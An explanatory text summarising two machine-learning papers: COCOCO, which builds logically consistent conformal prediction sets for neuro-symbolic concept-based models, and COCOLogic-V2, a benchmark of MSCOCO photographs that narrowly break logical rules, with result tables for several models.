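If a model's concepts are unreliable, it can help to report several candidates instead of one. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, introduce a method called COCOCO that does this for a model that has already been trained. It builds on conformal prediction, which chooses the size of a set of answers so that the set contains the right one with a given frequency:

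1. Researchers take calibration examples with known answers and calculate how improbable the model considered each correct answer.
2. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest of these values as the threshold.
3. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose value does not exceed the threshold.

If new inputs resemble the calibration examples, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. The guarantee is an average over many inputs, so it does not apply to each input separately.

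COCOCO builds one set of labels and one set of concept combinations, then uses the rule to prune both. Suppose the task is to add two digits, the label set is {6, 7}, and the concept set contains the pairs (4, 2) and (9, 2). COCOCO removes (9, 2) because its sum, 11, is not in the label set, and removes 7 because neither pair adds up to it. This leaves the label 6 and the pair (4, 2). Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such pass always makes the two sets consistent.

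Pruning weakens the guarantee. If the pictures really showed a 9 and a 2, pruning with the mistaken label set would have removed the correct pair. If each original set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, each pruned set is guaranteed to contain it at least 80% of the time.

The rule must also be correct and complete. In one photo dataset, dogs have the same listed attributes as horses, and automobiles the same as trucks, so even the correct attributes lead to the right class only 80% of the time. This lowers the guarantee for the labels to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%.

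A program can cover the correct concepts without concept labels by listing every combination of concepts that leads to a label in the label set. If that set contains the right label and the rule is correct, the list contains the right combination, so 90% coverage of the labels gives 90% coverage of the concepts. But the lists are long and barely depend on the picture. A predicted sum of 11 permits eight pairs of digits, and a prediction of "odd" in the parity task permits 50. Shorter lists require calibration examples with concept labels, though the labels for different concepts can come from different examples.

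Bortolotti and colleagues compared COCOCO with an earlier method that prunes only the labels. The table gives the results with DeepProbLog and a target of 90% for each original set.

| Dataset | Concept combinations, earlier method → COCOCO | Coverage of correct concepts, earlier method → COCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% |
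| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% |

On the chest X-rays, DeepProbLog's single best guess had all the concepts right only 47% of the time, so a list of about three combinations that includes the correct one 83% of the time is useful. A list of 53 combinations for a restaurant review is of little use. In another version of the method, the user sets a maximum size and receives the corresponding guarantee. On the X-rays, sets limited to two labels contained the correct label 91% of the time, and sets limited to five concept combinations contained the correct combination 89% of the time.

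The large reduction on MNIST-EvenOdd, from 100 digit pairs to 12, is less impressive than it looks because it comes entirely from the predicted sums and arithmetic. Bortolotti and colleagues trained this model without concept labels, and its digit scores were so unreliable that the original concept set had to contain all 100 pairs. Pruning that set leaves exactly the pairs that add up to one of the predicted sums. It also hides from the user that the digit scores are useless, which the full set would have shown.

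COCOCO guarantees that the two sets are consistent, since every remaining combination leads to a remaining label. It does not change the network, so it can reveal poor grounding but cannot repair it. It also does not make the explanation more faithful, because the list gives combinations that could be true without identifying the one that led to the model's answer. The method can become impractical with many concepts, and Bortolotti and colleagues give the driving dataset BDD-OIA as an example.

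### Photographs that narrowly break a rule

Even with correct concepts, a model may learn the wrong rule for combining them. Ordinary test sets can hide this because most negative examples are easy to reject. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with negatives that only just break the rule.

They wrote ten rules about the objects in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. One rule, "Double Serving", requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. They first listed every way to satisfy each rule. For "Double Serving", these are bottle and cup, bottle and pizza, or cup and pizza, each without the third item. They then reversed one condition at a time. Removing the cup from "bottle and cup, no pizza" leaves only a bottle, and adding a pizza gives all three items. For counting rules, such as "exactly three cups", they changed the number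 instead.

The full dataset has 25,000 photographs for training and 3,500 for testing. In the table, overall accuracy gives equal weight to positive and negative examples. All the near misses are negative, so random guessing would get 50% of them right.

| Source of the concepts | Label predictor | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Linear | 94.0% | 44.1% |
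| True object labels | Small neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Object detector | Small neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| CLIP | Small neural network | 86.5% | 27.1% |
| None (ordinary network) | – | 86.8% | 40.5% |

The first row tests the label predictor alone, because the concepts there are correct by construction. A linear predictor cannot represent "exactly two of three". If adding a second item always raises the score above the threshold, every item must have a positive weight, so adding the third raises the score further above it. The model's explanation would be faithful and its concepts well grounded, but its rule would be wrong. The small neural network could learn the rules from true labels, but with detected objects it did no better than chance on near misses, despite 92% overall accuracy.

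Steinmann and colleagues also made a smaller version, with 24 training photographs per rule, to test three general-purpose AI models. Each model had to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to new pictures. Claude Opus 4.7 was 75.5% accurate overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%. Claude correctly rejected 80.5% of the near misses but accepted only 65.9% of the pictures that satisfied the rule. It stated one rule exactly, but for "Double Serving" it described a related theme and missed the exact count.

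A program that searches for explicit rules scored 72.3% when another AI model identified the objects, and 89.2% when it received the true objects. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising what was in the photographs.

COCOLogic-V2 tests whether a model follows the intended rule near the points where the answer changes, which neither overall accuracy nor a consistency check can establish. It does not improve the model, and it depends on human annotations of the objects. It can also miss other shortcuts. For example, one rule requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, with at least one of each, and Steinmann and colleagues warn that a model could predict whether an image satisfies this rule from the presence of water.
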